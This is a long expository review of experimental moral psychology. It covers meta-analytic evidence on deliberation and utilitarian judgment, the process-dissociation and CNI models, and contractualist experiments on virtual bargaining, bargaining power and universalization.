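Individual experiments on hurry and distraction have given conflicting results. *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* describes several in which people made fewer consequence-based choices while memorizing dots or digits, as the theory predicts. But *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (Tinghög and colleagues, 2016) reports one of the largest experiments, in which 543 people under time pressure gave consequence-based answers to 48.6% of the dilemmas, compared with 45.3% for 559 people who had to wait before answering. The difference was not statistically significant, and it was in the opposite direction from what the theory predicts. A separate experiment with 311 people found no significant effect of cognitive load.

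*The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* (Rehren, 2024) combined 68 studies with 14,003 participants. In these studies, researchers distracted people, tired them out, hurried or delayed them, or encouraged them to rely on reflection or intuition. The table gives the average effect as *g*, a measure similar to *d*. Positive numbers mean that more deliberation went with more consequence-based judgment. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, which show the values reasonably compatible with the data.

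| Studies included, or method of correction | Average effect (*g*) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.06 | 0.00 to 0.12 |
| Personal dilemmas only | 0.03 | −0.06 to 0.13 |
| Studies with a successful check that the method worked | 0.11 | 0.01 to 0.21 |
| All published studies, after filling in apparently missing results | −0.02 | −0.09 to 0.05 |
| All published studies, after a stronger correction for missing results | −0.11 | −0.20 to −0.02 |

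The overall effect was tiny and fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.057). If half of a group would approve of a sacrifice, an effect of 0.06 would raise that share to about 52%. The corrections address publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish results that support a theory and of researchers to leave other results unpublished. Rehren found very few small published studies with results against the theory, which suggests that some are missing. The stronger correction tends to overcorrect, so its negative result is better evidence of no effect than of a reverse effect.

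Defenders of the theory could object that the methods often failed to change how much people deliberated. The third row of the table partly supports this objection, although the studies in that row did not differ significantly from the rest. Studies that combined several methods should have changed deliberation the most, yet their average effect was slightly negative (*g* = −0.09). Rehren adds that if the methods did fail, the experiments are not evidence for the theory either.

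Deliberation may make people more consequence-based about some dilemmas and less so about others, which would leave the average effect near zero. Results did vary much more than chance would explain, mostly among results from the same study. But Rehren's comparisons do not reveal a sensible pattern of this kind. For instance, effects were larger among students and Europeans, which no version of the theory had predicted.

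Another possibility is that hurry and distraction make people more reluctant to act, rather than changing their moral reasoning. Gawronski and colleagues describe two experiments that used the CNI model, a statistical model that separates sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to rules and a general preference for doing nothing. Cognitive load affected only the preference for doing nothing. People may avoid acting when they feel unable to think a decision through, and in a standard dilemma this caution would look like rule-based judgment.

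Extra time can also make people cautious. Hashimoto, Maeda and Matsumura (2022), in *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, put the switch case to 119 female students in Japan. Given five seconds, 52.9% thought they should pull the lever. The share fell to 43.7% when they answered again without a time limit, and to 37.0% after they discussed the case in small groups. At every stage, students who did not want to be responsible for harming the one person were less likely to favour pulling the lever. Agreement with statements about rights and dignity had no reliable effect until after the discussion, so the drop between the first two answers does not look like a shift to rule-based judgment.

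Hashimoto and colleagues did not vary the order of the stages, and students answered questions about their reasons before reconsidering. Those questions mentioned regret and responsibility, and could have changed some minds even without the extra time. The later drop could also have come from students wanting to agree with their classmates.

### People who reason more

Another way to test the theory is to see whether people who are good at reasoning, or inclined to do it, make more consequence-based judgments. Patil and colleagues ran eight such studies. In the first two, which used standard dilemmas, better reasoners tended to approve of sacrifices, but the combined evidence was inconclusive.

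Five later studies, with 2,125 participants in total, paired each standard dilemma with one in which the harm would achieve much less. For example, participants considered animal experiments that could lead to a life-saving drug and similar ones that could lead to a skin-smoothing cosmetic. Someone who objects to harm as such should reject both, while someone who is thinking about consequences should accept only the first. The comparison let Patil and colleagues measure concern for outcomes separately from reluctance to do harm. On average, people who reasoned more were more concerned about outcomes, but the researchers found no link between reasoning and reluctance to do harm. This is better evidence for the theory than the standard dilemmas, because it suggests that people who reason more are not simply more comfortable with hurting others.

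Four of these studies also tested Cushman and Crockett's account. Participants played games that measure how far someone plans ahead. In one game, players began each round at one of two launch sites and chose a spaceship to one of two planets, where they collected treasure. Each site had its own ship to each planet. Suppose a player finds a lot of treasure on the red planet and then starts from the other site. A player who remembers the routes and plans ahead will take that site's ship to the red planet, but one who only repeats rewarded choices will have learned nothing from that reward about which ship to take. Players who planned ahead tended to show more concern for outcomes in the dilemmas, though Patil and colleagues call the support for the account modest and found that its strength depended on the game.

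Not every measure of reasoning gives the same result. Bostyn, De Keersmaecker and colleagues (2019) found no relationship between intelligence and consequence-based judgment in three studies with 675 participants (correlation −0.02). Patil and colleagues also cite research by Nick Byrd and Paul Conway, in which people who did well on either tricky arithmetic problems or logic problems showed more concern for outcomes, and those who did well on logic problems also showed more reluctance to do harm.

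Patil's findings are compatible with Rehren's. Over many years, education or argument may have led people who enjoy reasoning to care more about outcomes, even if a few extra seconds of thought do not change a particular judgment. Or something else about these people, such as their upbringing, may explain both their reasoning and their moral views, and correlations cannot show which explanation is correct.

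### Thinking about reasons

Experiments on time and load control how much people can think, but not what they think about. In *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, Ng, Luke and Gawronski (2023) asked some participants to consider reasons that would justify their answers and told them they would have to explain some of those answers later. Others went with their gut reactions. Everyone judged 48 dilemmas based on real events, and the researchers analysed the answers with the CNI model.

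In all three experiments, thinking about reasons made people more sensitive to moral rules. The effect sizes (*d*) were 0.54 with 165 participants, 0.36 with 249 and 0.36 with 503. Sensitivity to consequences increased only in the second experiment (*d* = 0.26). Answers to standard dilemmas did not differ significantly in any of the experiments, so the effect on rules would not have been visible from those dilemmas alone. In the first experiment, the clearest change was in cases where a rule required someone to act even though acting would do more harm than good. People who thought about reasons approved of acting in 7.6 of these 12 cases on average, compared with 6.7 for those who followed their gut reactions.

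The third experiment included a group who took a moment to think about their intuitions. They were no more sensitive to rules than people who followed their gut reactions, and less sensitive than those who thought about reasons (*d* = 0.46). The three groups took about the same time, so the effect came from what people thought about rather than how long they spent thinking.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that rule-based judgment is mainly emotional and deliberation is mainly about weighing outcomes. They do not prove that the participants found better reasons, because people who expect to explain themselves may choose whatever answer is easiest to defend. "You should not kill an innocent person" is easier to defend to a stranger than a calculation that favours killing one. Ng and colleagues had no group that expected to explain its answers without being told to think about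 reasons, so they could not separate the two influences.

Thinking more does not reliably lead people to give more weight to consequences. The average effect of the methods Rehren reviewed is close to zero, and the most consistent effect of reflecting on reasons is that people pay more attention to rules. A person who changes her mind after thinking about the footbridge dilemma may have counted the lives again, remembered a promise or begun to worry about being blamed.

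## Statistical models that separate the influences on a judgment

Someone who refuses to push the man off the footbridge may be following a rule, may prefer not to act, or may not much care whether the five people live. To tell these attitudes apart, researchers need cases in which the attitudes lead to different answers, and a statistical model to infer the attitudes from those answers.

Laakasuo and Sundvall (2016), in *Are Utilitarian/Deontological Preferences Unidimensional?*, analysed answers to 12 widely used dilemmas and found that a single scale, from deontological to utilitarian, described them well. They took this as a sign of a single mental mechanism. But in these dilemmas, a firm rule, a reluctance to act and indifference to outcomes would all move a person towards the deontological end, so a single scale could fit the answers even if several influences produced them.

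### Process dissociation

In 2013, Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski borrowed a method called process dissociation from memory research. They used the kind of paired dilemmas that Patil and colleagues later adopted, with a worthwhile harm in one version and a nearly pointless one in the other, where the rule and the consequences both favour refusing. The model assumes that consequences decide a person's answer with probability *U*. When they do not, a rule against harm decides it with probability *D*. If neither does, the person accepts the harm. This gives two equations:

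chance of refusing a pointless harm = *U* + (1 − *U*) × *D*

chance of refusing a worthwhile harm = (1 − *U*) × *D*

*U* is the refusal rate for pointless sacrifices minus the rate for worthwhile ones, and *D* is the rate for worthwhile ones divided by 1 − *U*. Suppose Ann and Ben each refuse half of the worthwhile sacrifices, but Ann refuses 90% of the pointless ones and Ben only 55%. Ann's *U* is 0.40 and her *D* is 0.83, while Ben's are 0.05 and 0.53. A standard experiment could not distinguish them, although what the harm achieves has almost no effect on Ben's judgments.

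Gawronski and colleagues report that in the first experiments, distraction lowered *U* but not *D*, while making the harm more salient raised *D* but not *U*. Both results fit dual-process theory. But refusing means doing nothing in both versions of these dilemmas, so someone who simply dislikes acting also gets a high *D*.

### The CNI model

To solve this problem, Gawronski, Conway and three others published the CNI model in 2017. It adds cases in which a norm requires someone to act. Gawronski and Ng (2024), in *Beyond Trolleyology*, illustrate the four types of case with a hospital director whose patient, a foreign student, has a contagious virus. In two versions, the director can stop the virus from spreading with a medicine that would kill the student. In the other two, the student will die unless the director lets her out of quarantine to get treatment at home, which could spread the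 virus. In each pair, the virus kills children and old people in one version and only gives them stomach cramps in the other.

The model works like a tree with three forks. The person gives whichever answer has the better consequences with probability *C*. If consequences do not determine the answer, the person follows the norm with probability *N*. If the norm doesn't determine it either, the person does nothing with probability *I* and acts with probability 1 − *I*. An *I* above 0.5 means a general preference for inaction.

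An imaginary person with *C* = 0.3, *N* = 0.4 and *I* = 0.5 follows neither consequences nor norms in 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 of her answers, and she acts in half of those, or 0.21. When the norm forbids a beneficial act, consequences add 0.3, so her probability of acting is 0.51. When the norm requires an act whose costs exceed its benefits, the norm adds 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, so the probability is 0.49. It is 0.79 when both favour acting and 0.21 when both oppose it. The table compares her with two other imaginary people.

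| Type of case | Hospital example | *C* = 0.3, *N* = 0.4, *I* = 0.5 | *C* = 0.3, *N* = 0, *I* = 0.7 | *C* = 0, *N* = 0, *I* = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm forbids acting, benefits exceed costs | Give the medicine to stop a deadly virus | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Norm forbids acting, costs exceed benefits | Give the medicine to stop stomach cramps | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Norm requires acting, benefits exceed costs | Send her home, risking stomach cramps | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
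| Norm requires acting, costs exceed benefits | Send her home, risking deaths | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.51 |

All three people approve of the standard sacrifice, in the top row, equally often. The second ignores norms and tends to do nothing, and the third ignores both norms and consequences. Process dissociation uses only the first two rows, so it would give the first two people identical scores (*U* = 0.30 and *D* = 0.70). In general, its *U* equals *C*, and its *D* combines the other two influences: *D* = *N* + (1 − *N*) × *I*.

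Under this formula, two findings about distraction conflict. In the later experiments with the CNI model, distraction raised *I* and changed nothing else. That should raise *D* in process dissociation, but in 2013 distraction lowered *U* and left *D* unchanged. Process dissociation's failure to separate norms from a dislike of acting cannot explain the conflict.

Researchers estimate *C*, *N* and *I* by finding the values that best fit participants' answers. *More utilitarian judgment in Internet addiction?* compared Chinese adults with high and low scores on a test of internet addiction. The overall estimates were 0.12 for *C*, 0.25 for *N* and 0.45 for *I*, which imply that about two-thirds of the answers depended on neither consequences nor norms.

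Jonathan Baron and Geoffrey Goodwin objected that participants often disagree with the researchers about which option the norm or the consequences favour. Gawronski, Conway and colleagues (2020) replied in *On the validity of the CNI model of moral decision-making* that the critics had misunderstood the model. Gawronski and Ng explain that the model describes patterns in people's answers, not their thoughts. A high *N* means that someone's answers conform to norms, whether or not she has any norm in mind. This defence makes the model easier to defend but less informative about frameworks, because a high *C* no longer shows that a person was thinking about good and harm.

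### What changes the estimates

Gawronski and Ng review 67 studies that used the model, with 16,532 participants. The wording of the question has a consistent effect. People asked whether they *would* perform an act are less sensitive to norms than people asked whether it is acceptable (*r* = −0.15), and more inclined to do nothing (*r* = 0.22). In a standard dilemma, lower sensitivity to norms favours the sacrifice while the inclination to do nothing opposes it, so the two effects can cancel out. Reluctance to act may also partly explain why people call some acts permissible but say they would not perform them.

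Moods can also affect sensitivity to norms. Students became less sensitive to norms after listening to happy music or writing about a time they felt envious, and more sensitive after writing about guilt. Sad and angry music had no reliable effect. Background music is not a good reason to take a norm less seriously, so these changes count against the idea that people respond only to morally relevant differences. A change in *C* found in four experiments is easier to defend, since consequences had less influence when the dilemmas said that outcomes "might" happen rather than that they "will".

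Gawronski and Ng also reanalysed data from 702 Polish participants who had answered both the CNI dilemmas and the two trolley cases. Differences in *C* predicted answers to the switch case better than answers to the footbridge case, and differences in *N* did the reverse. A preference for inaction predicted only the footbridge answers.

This pattern does not by itself show that people judge the switch case by consequences and the footbridge case by a rule, because the scoring model produces a similar one even if each person's weights stay the same in both cases. If the push is a breach of size 6 and the diversion a breach of size 2, a person's weight on rules, *r*, counts three times as much in the footbridge case. Differences between people in *r* will therefore matter more there.

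### One sensitivity or several

The CNI model assumes that *C* is the same in all four types of case, and that *N* is the same whether a norm forbids or requires an act. In the table, for example, better consequences raise the first person's chance of acting by 0.30 under either kind of norm. With only two possible answers, the four types of case yield four proportions, which is too few to estimate a separate *C* and *N* for each. In *Invariance violations and the CNI model of moral judgments* (2023), Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer tested the assumptions by also letting participants skip a dilemma when they could not decide. This third answer doubled the number of proportions. The model that best balanced accuracy and simplicity had four values of *C* and two of *N*.

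The variation in *C* is unsurprising. When the benefits outweigh the harm in these dilemmas, many lives may be at stake, but otherwise the harm might only spare people mild discomfort. The variation in *N* is more puzzling. In *Norm conflicts and morality*, Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer (2026) again found that norms had more influence when they required an act than when they forbade one. In their dilemmas, the required act was cancelling a harmful plan that an assistant had made on the participant's behalf. The same prohibition on harm applied in both cases, but Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer suggest that people react more strongly when someone else plans the harm in their name.

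A person's score for *C* or *N* is therefore an average over cases in which she may respond quite differently. It can still measure something lasting about her. Gawronski and Ng cite a study in which scores one month apart correlated at 0.81 for *C* and 0.84 for *N*. People can keep the same ranking even if consequences influence all of them more in some cases than in others.

A varying *C* also does not prove that anyone shifts frameworks. *C* is the probability that consequences decide an answer, which is different from the weight a person gives them. Even if a person's weights stayed fixed, consequences would decide their answer more often when five lives were at stake than when a few stomach cramps were. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer kept the number of lives at five against one, so their results cannot show whether the weights changed.

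Some of the variation may not be moral. A minority of participants seem to have confused the two answers when the choice was whether to cancel the assistant's plan. These people had lower estimates for *C* and *N* and a higher one for *I*, so their estimates partly reflected confusion rather than a moral outlook.

### Feeling torn

People skip cases more often when norms and consequences conflict. The CNI model does not predict this if people skip only when neither one decides. In the model, norms matter only when consequences have not already settled the answer, so a person can never feel torn between the two. The chance that neither decides is the same in all four types of case, so people should skip each type equally often.

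Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer's 2026 model adds a step for these cases, in which the person may notice the conflict and then either resolve it or skip the dilemma. If she resolves it, she favours consequences with probability *C* / (*C* + *N*) and the norm otherwise. With *C* = 0.3 and *N* = 0.4, she would favour consequences in 43% of the conflicts she resolves.

Researchers tested the model with 1,013 people, who rated on a seven-point scale how torn they felt after each dilemma. Ratings averaged about two points higher when norms and consequences conflicted. The model's estimate of how often each person noticed a conflict correlated only weakly with these ratings (0.34 in one group and 0.13 in the other). The groups had received different instructions about skipping, which strongly affected how undecided they appeared. People told that undecided participants skip at most 10% of the time skipped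 about 2% of the conflict dilemmas, while those told at least 25% skipped about 13%.

Another experiment compared 308 people who could skip with 297 who had to choose. When norms and consequences conflicted, people who had to choose and decided to act were as likely to feel torn as confident. Those who could skip but decided to act were 12 percentage points more likely to feel confident than torn. Among people who decided not to act, confidence was more likely by 17 points if they had to choose and by 27 points if they could skip. People who felt torn probably skipped, which removed their answers from the comparison, so the option to skip may not have made anyone surer. Forcing a choice therefore means counting some undecided people as followers of a rule or of consequences.

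The CNI model failed to reproduce the average answers even for people who had to choose. The new model matched the averages for people who could skip, but not the full variation between people. Gawronski and Ng do not present the CNI model as a theory of how people think, so its failure to account for feeling torn is not a serious fault. The variation in *C* and *N* is a bigger problem because it affects the model's description of the answers.

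*Moral preference reversals* (2024) also suggests that people sometimes construct their moral judgments on the spot. If they do, an option to skip may do more than reveal existing indecision.

### People who switch on principle

Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer also asked which way of judging people would endorse. They tested 787 participants in two sessions a week apart. In one session, the victim's death was the means of saving five others, and in the other it was a side effect. After judging the dilemmas, participants read an exchange between two fictional people, one defending the rule against harm and the other defending the greater good. They then chose whose work deserved approval, which determines whether a worker gets paid on the website they were using.

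Participants fell into four groups based on their choices. In both sessions, 54% sided with the rule and 22% with the greater good. Another 10% sided with the rule when the death was a means and with the greater good when it was a side effect. The remaining 14% leaned neither way but stood out for thinking that people are obliged to make sacrifices for distant strangers.

The 10% were following the doctrine of double effect, which treats harm as worse when someone intends it as a means. They changed frameworks between sessions, but they were prepared to defend the change. The same distinction also influenced how the other groups judged the dilemmas. Norms counted for more, and consequences for less, when the death was a means. Most participants' judgments therefore depended partly on a distinction they did not endorse when choosing between the two fictional people.

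The wording may have contributed to this result. The victim "will die" in the first kind of dilemma but "will highly likely die" in the second. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer calculate that this difference changes the expected number of deaths by at most 0.1, which seems too little to reverse a judgment.

### Accepting harm and caring about everyone

Someone who consistently favours the greater good in dilemmas may be less utilitarian in other situations. *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (Guy Kahane and colleagues, 2018) separates two parts of utilitarian thinking. *Instrumental harm* is the willingness to hurt some people to help a greater number. *Impartial beneficence* is equal concern for everyone's welfare, even when it requires great personal sacrifice.

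Kahane and colleagues measure each part with the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, nine statements that people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). One of the four statements about instrumental harm is that it is right to harm an innocent person if this is necessary to help many others, and one of the five about impartial beneficence is that people must sacrifice a leg if nothing else will save another person's life (Carron, Blanc and colleagues, *The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale*, 2023). People who accept instrumental harm tend to score higher on psychopathy and lower on empathy, while those who endorse impartial beneficence tend to show the opposite pattern. Some studies find that people who agree with one set of statements are more likely to agree with the other, but other studies find no such link.

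The CNI model helps explain why people with psychopathic traits give more "utilitarian" answers to standard dilemmas. Combining the available studies, Gawronski and Ng found that psychopathy was associated with much less sensitivity to norms (*r* = −0.45), and with slightly less sensitivity to consequences (−0.15) and less preference for inaction (−0.16). People with these traits accept more sacrifices because norms and a reluctance to act restrain them less, not because they care more about the outcome. Acceptance of instrumental harm had a similar correlation with sensitivity to norms (−0.44) and no reliable correlation with sensitivity to consequences.

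Impartial beneficence had no reliable link with sensitivity to consequences either. Gawronski and Ng compare this to the common finding that people say one thing and do another. But the statement about the leg is about what people should give up themselves, while most of the dilemmas involve choosing between other people's interests. Someone could sincerely hold demanding views about personal sacrifice and ordinary views about choices between other people's interests.

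Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer's participants fit this distinction. Those who sided with the greater good did not generally think that people must make sacrifices for distant strangers. In a version of the switch case where they could sacrifice themselves instead, they were more likely to sacrifice the bystander than people who sided with the rule were. Yet within this group, people with more psychopathic traits were less sensitive to consequences, which suggests that the rest were not merely comfortable with harm. The researchers conclude that they had a genuine but limited concern for the greater good, which covered the lives at stake in the dilemma but not sacrifices for distant strangers.

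## Experiments on judging by agreement

Psychologists can learn little about agreement-based judgment from the classic trolley cases, because the man on the footbridge would hardly agree to be pushed. The CNI model does not measure this kind of judgment, so someone who spares the man because he would object gets a higher score for following norms. To test whether people judge by agreement, psychologists have to invent situations in which breaking a rule could leave everyone better off if they share the benefits.

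### The bargain two people would strike

Bargaining theory offers a way to predict what people would settle on. The Nash bargaining solution, which evenly splits the ten tokens worth $1 each to one person and $2 each to another, also takes account of what each person would get without a deal. In full, it maximizes the product

(first person's payoff − first person's fallback) × (second person's payoff − second person's fallback),

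where a fallback is what someone gets if the two fail to agree. The even split assumes that both fallbacks are zero.

Fallbacks can change the result, because a person who needs the deal less can get better terms. If the first person could get $4 without a deal, the largest product would come from giving her seven tokens and the other person three.

Virtual bargaining does not require anyone to do this arithmetic, only to imagine roughly how a negotiation would go.

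### Painting a neighbour's house

A wealthy stranger offers Hank $1 million to paint his neighbour's house blue. The neighbour is on holiday, Hank cannot reach him, and the stranger wants an answer today. Under ordinary property rules, Hank should refuse, but the neighbour might be delighted to have a blue house if Hank gave him half the money.

In *The Cognitive Mechanisms of Contractualist Moral Decision-Making*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues asked online participants whether it was most morally acceptable for Hank to refuse, keep the money, donate it to charity or give some of it to the neighbour. Refusing respects the neighbour's property, donating does the most good, and sharing is what the neighbour would probably agree to. Sharing was the most popular answer among the 48 people who read this story. Many proposed an even split, and many others proposed $5,000, roughly the cost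 of repainting the house.

Other participants read that painters had painted the neighbour's house blue by mistake, and that a stranger then gave Hank $1 million unconditionally. They were about as likely to say that Hank should give the neighbour something, but nearly all of them suggested a small sum for repainting. People seem to think that the neighbour deserves a share of the profit only if Hank made it by using the neighbour's house.

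In a small follow-up, 24 people explained their reasoning in their own words. About three-quarters said Hank should accept the offer, and 61% of those brought up paying the neighbour without prompting. Nobody mentioned charity. But only 43% of the group thought there was an *ethical* way to accept. One of the others wrote, "It's not ethical but who cares it's a million dollars". Some people who recommend the deal may therefore be giving practical advice rather than a moral judgment.

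In *When rules are over-ruled*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) varied both the payment and the damage. They divided 360 participants into six groups. Five groups read that the stranger was offering $100, $1,000, $10,000, $100,000 or $1 million, and the sixth read that he was threatening to kill Hank's son. Each participant judged whether it was acceptable for Hank to do each of ten things, from painting the neighbour's mailbox to demolishing his house. Another 100 people estimated the smallest payment an owner would accept for each kind of damage. The table shows what different ways of judging predict.

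| Way of judging | Effect of a higher payment | Effect of worse damage | Where the money should go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule against touching others' property | None | None | No prediction |
| Rule that weighs more heavily against serious damage | None | Less acceptable | No prediction |
| Greatest total benefit | More acceptable | Less acceptable | Wherever it does the most good |
| Hank's own interests, plus some concern for the neighbour | More acceptable | Less acceptable | Enough to the neighbour to make up for the damage |
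| Agreement | More acceptable | Less acceptable | Compensation for the neighbour, or a share of the profit |

On average, people found Hank's act more acceptable when the payment was higher and less acceptable when the damage was worse (both *p* < 0.0001). Neither kind of rule predicts both effects. But 59.7% of participants rejected every request they read about, as a strict rule would require, so the effects came from the other 123 people. Payment and damage still affected their answers when Levine and colleagues analysed them separately.

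Virtual bargaining therefore fits the minority who were open to breaking the rule. Levine and colleagues suggest that some of the rest may also have imagined a negotiation but expected the neighbour to be outraged. They propose testing this by telling such people that the neighbour would gladly accept the damage in return for compensation. Someone following a strict rule would still refuse, while someone who had worried about the neighbour's reaction should relent. Most participants approved when Hank's son would otherwise die, so few can have thought the rule had no exceptions.

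Judging by agreement and judging by total benefit both predict the observed effects of payment and damage, so those effects cannot show which one people use. Levine and colleagues therefore also asked how much Hank should pay the neighbour if he accepted the stranger's offer. The answers clustered around three amounts: half of the stranger's payment, the cost of the damage and, when the damage cost more than the payment, the whole payment. Levine and colleagues count all three as support for virtual bargaining.

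The Nash solution fits only the first of the three answers. If the neighbour would want $5,000 for the trouble of repainting, the product of the two gains is largest when Hank pays him $502,500, which is the $5,000 plus half of what remains. A payment of exactly $5,000 would leave the neighbour no better off, so he would have no particular reason to agree. If the damage costs more than the stranger is paying, the neighbour would not agree even if he got all the money, so handing it over looks more like making amends than keeping a bargain. The virtual bargaining account can accommodate all three answers because it leaves open which bargain people will imagine, but this also makes it harder to refute.

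Two further experiments provide stronger tests. In one, Hank reads in the newspaper that painters repainted Carol's house by mistake. A stranger then offers him $1 million to paint a house chosen at random from the phone book, which turns out to be Steve's. Hank knows neither of them. Someone concerned with total benefit should want Hank to give the money to charity, and someone with a general concern for other people should treat Steve and Carol alike. Of 163 participants, 42.3% said Hank should accept and give money only to Steve, and none said he should give money only to Carol. About 10% wanted him to pay both. Only 1.8% chose charity, while 41.7% said he should refuse.

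In the other experiment, Hank knows that his neighbour is either reasonable and would probably agree to the deal, or unreasonable and would probably refuse it even if he thought it would leave him better off. The first attempt, with 145 participants, was inconclusive (*p* = 0.055), so Levine and colleagues repeated it with 582. In the combined results, people were clearly more likely to recommend sharing the money when the neighbour was reasonable, with an effect size equivalent to a correlation of about 0.29. This is the most direct evidence that people consider what a particular person would accept.

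### Decisions with real money

People may approve of sharing a stranger's hypothetical million but behave differently when their own money is at stake. In *Contractualist Concerns Shape Moral Decisions and Moral Judgments*, Le Pargneux, Chater and Zeitoun (2022) report five experiments with 3,636 participants. They preregistered all five, recording their plans before collecting the data. The experiments included a game with real payments, a kind of game they also describe in *Contractualist Moral Decision Making*.

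Two players hold tickets in a lottery in which one of ten tickets will win. The first player starts with three tickets and the second with two. The first player can release the other five only by destroying one of the second player's tickets. She can refuse, or she can destroy the ticket and then keep all five, donate them or split them. If she keeps three and gives the second player two, her chance of winning rises from 30% to 60%. His chance rises from 20% to 30% despite the destroyed ticket, so he has good reason to accept the loss.

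In an experiment with 1,204 participants, many split the tickets or kept them all. Far fewer refused, as a rule about property would require, or donated, which had the highest total expected payoff. Most participants judged splitting to be the most morally acceptable option, but fewer chose it. The results were similar in an experiment with 1,205 people that replaced the tickets with tokens of a definite value. Decisions and judgments were less consistent with judging by agreement in versions where the second player was less likely to seem affected by the choice.

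A third experiment, with 355 participants, tested whether thinking about a negotiation changes what people do. Some participants first imagined the two players talking and said what the players would decide together. These participants then made more of the choices that both players could accept. Imagining a negotiation can therefore influence a decision, though some participants may just have wanted to be consistent with their earlier answer. The experiment also does not show how often people imagine negotiations when nobody tells them to.

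The researchers' conclusions became more cautious over time. The 2022 report describes concerns such as agreement and consent as heavily shaping people's decisions. *Contractualist tendencies and reasoning in moral judgment and decision making* (2024), a journal article on five preregistered experiments with 4,103 participants, reports that many people made choices the affected parties would have agreed to. The evidence that people reached their answers by *thinking* about agreement was weaker and applied only to some of them. For example, someone who just likes to share would also split the tickets, without thinking about agreement. In *An Experimental and Computational Analysis of Agreement-based Moral Cognition*, Le Pargneux, Zeitoun and colleagues (2023) tried to link choices to reasoning more closely by fitting a computational model to people's choices in a game with real payments. They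 concluded that the finer patterns in those choices required some agreement-based process.

### Bargaining power

Frank has dropped his wedding ring down a well, and Sam has dropped a cheap watch. To get them back, one man has to climb down and get muddy while the other holds the rope. Sam can more easily leave without his watch, so he has more bargaining power. If people judge by what the two would agree to, they should think it more acceptable for Sam to ask Frank to climb down than for Frank to ask Sam.

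Le Pargneux and Cushman, in *Moral Judgment Is Sensitive to Bargaining Power*, tested this prediction in five preregistered experiments with 3,025 Americans. Participants read short stories about pairs of men like Frank and Sam and rated how appropriate an act was, from 0 to 100. Asking the other man to do the unpleasant task was rated 60 on average when the stronger man asked and 42 when the weaker man did (*d* = 0.67). Flatly refusing to do it was rated 53 for the stronger man and 32 for the weaker (*d* = 0.81). Participants also judged the weaker man's refusal more harshly when they rated its wrongness, his blame or his character.

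In these stories, one man usually had more to lose than the other. In a second set, the stronger man instead had better alternatives. In one story, for example, he was a skilled volleyball player who could easily find another partner for a tournament. The effect in this second set was much smaller for requests (*d* = 0.13) and moderate for refusals (*d* = 0.44).

One result did not fit the researchers' prediction. In standard bargaining theory, a bigger advantage should win better terms. Le Pargneux and Cushman asked 754 people about refusals by the weaker party and varied how much he had at stake. In one story, he would earn a bonus of $1,000, $10,000 or $100,000 if a business deal went through. Average approval of the refusal hardly changed as the stakes rose (*d* = 0.06). People seem to have considered who had more at stake but not how much more. The tasks in the stories may partly explain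 this. Only one man can go down the well, so once Sam avoids the whole climb, a bigger advantage can't spare him any more work.

Contractualist philosophers disagree about whether power should count. In *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, Le Pargneux (2025) distinguishes two traditions. Followers of Thomas Hobbes think of morality as a deal that benefits self-interested people, who may have unequal power. Followers of Immanuel Kant ask what people would agree to if they respected each other as equals. Rawls rules out unequal power by having people choose without knowing their own position. The results fit the Hobbesian tradition better. Le Pargneux and Cushman warn that judgments that take power into account may help inequality persist, since people with better alternatives are often already better off.

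People do not always favour the stronger party, however. Roberts-Gaal, Le Pargneux and Cushman (2025), in *How the logic of bargaining shapes moral judgments about resource divisions*, asked people for the morally best way to divide a fixed sum between two unequal parties. When the parties were negotiating, people overwhelmingly favoured the one with the advantage, and their answers closely matched the predictions of bargaining theory. But when the money was a donation, they favoured equality or the worse-off party.

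This reversal could be evidence of a framework shift. The same inequality counts in favour of the advantaged party in one setting and against him in another, which a fixed weight on inequality cannot explain. To confirm a shift, researchers would need to show that the same individuals judge both ways, and rule out a single principle that covers both settings, such as rewarding people for what they bring to a deal and helping the needy when there is no deal.

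### What if everyone felt free to do it?

People can easily imagine a conversation between two neighbours, but not one between all the voters in a country. Universalization could be a shortcut for large groups, because if things would go badly when everyone felt free to do something, some members would probably object to letting everyone do it.

Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, predicted that people would consider how many others would do an act if they felt it was allowed, not just what would happen if everybody did it. Society would collapse if everybody became a dentist, but it is not wrong to become one, because everyone already feels free to do so and few people want to.

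They tested the prediction with *threshold problems*, in which an act is harmless if a few people do it but disastrous if many do. In the main example, 20 people on holiday are fishing at a lake. A new kind of hook would let each of them catch far more fish. If fewer than three people use it, nothing bad will happen. If more than seven use it, the fish population will certainly collapse by the end of the summer. One of them, John, would like to use the hook, and he knows how many of the others would like to. Participants also learned that the others who would like to use it would not do so.

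John's hook will therefore do no harm. But if 15 others are interested in using it, letting everyone do so would destroy the fishery. The table shows the judgments that four ways of judging would produce for different numbers of interested people.

| How someone judges John's use of the hook | 2 interested | 5 interested | 15 interested |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would happen if everyone felt free to use it | Acceptable | Doubtful | Wrong |
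| What John's hook will actually do | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| What John's hook would add if all the others used theirs | Acceptable | Wrong, because it might cause the collapse | Harmless, because the fish are lost anyway |
| Whether a rule forbids it | Same answer | Same answer | Same answer |

Levine and colleagues express universalization as a formula:

probability of accepting = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*τ* × (*U*(0) − *U*(*n*)) + *β*)).

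*U*(0) is how well things go for the whole group if nobody uses the hook, and *U*(*n*) is how well they go if all *n* interested people do. *τ* is how strongly the difference between the two affects the judgment, and *β* is a general leaning towards disapproval. Suppose *τ* is 0.5 and *β* is 0. If the group would be 3 units better off with all interested people using the hook, the probability of accepting John's act is 0.82. If the group would be 4 units worse off, it is 0.12.

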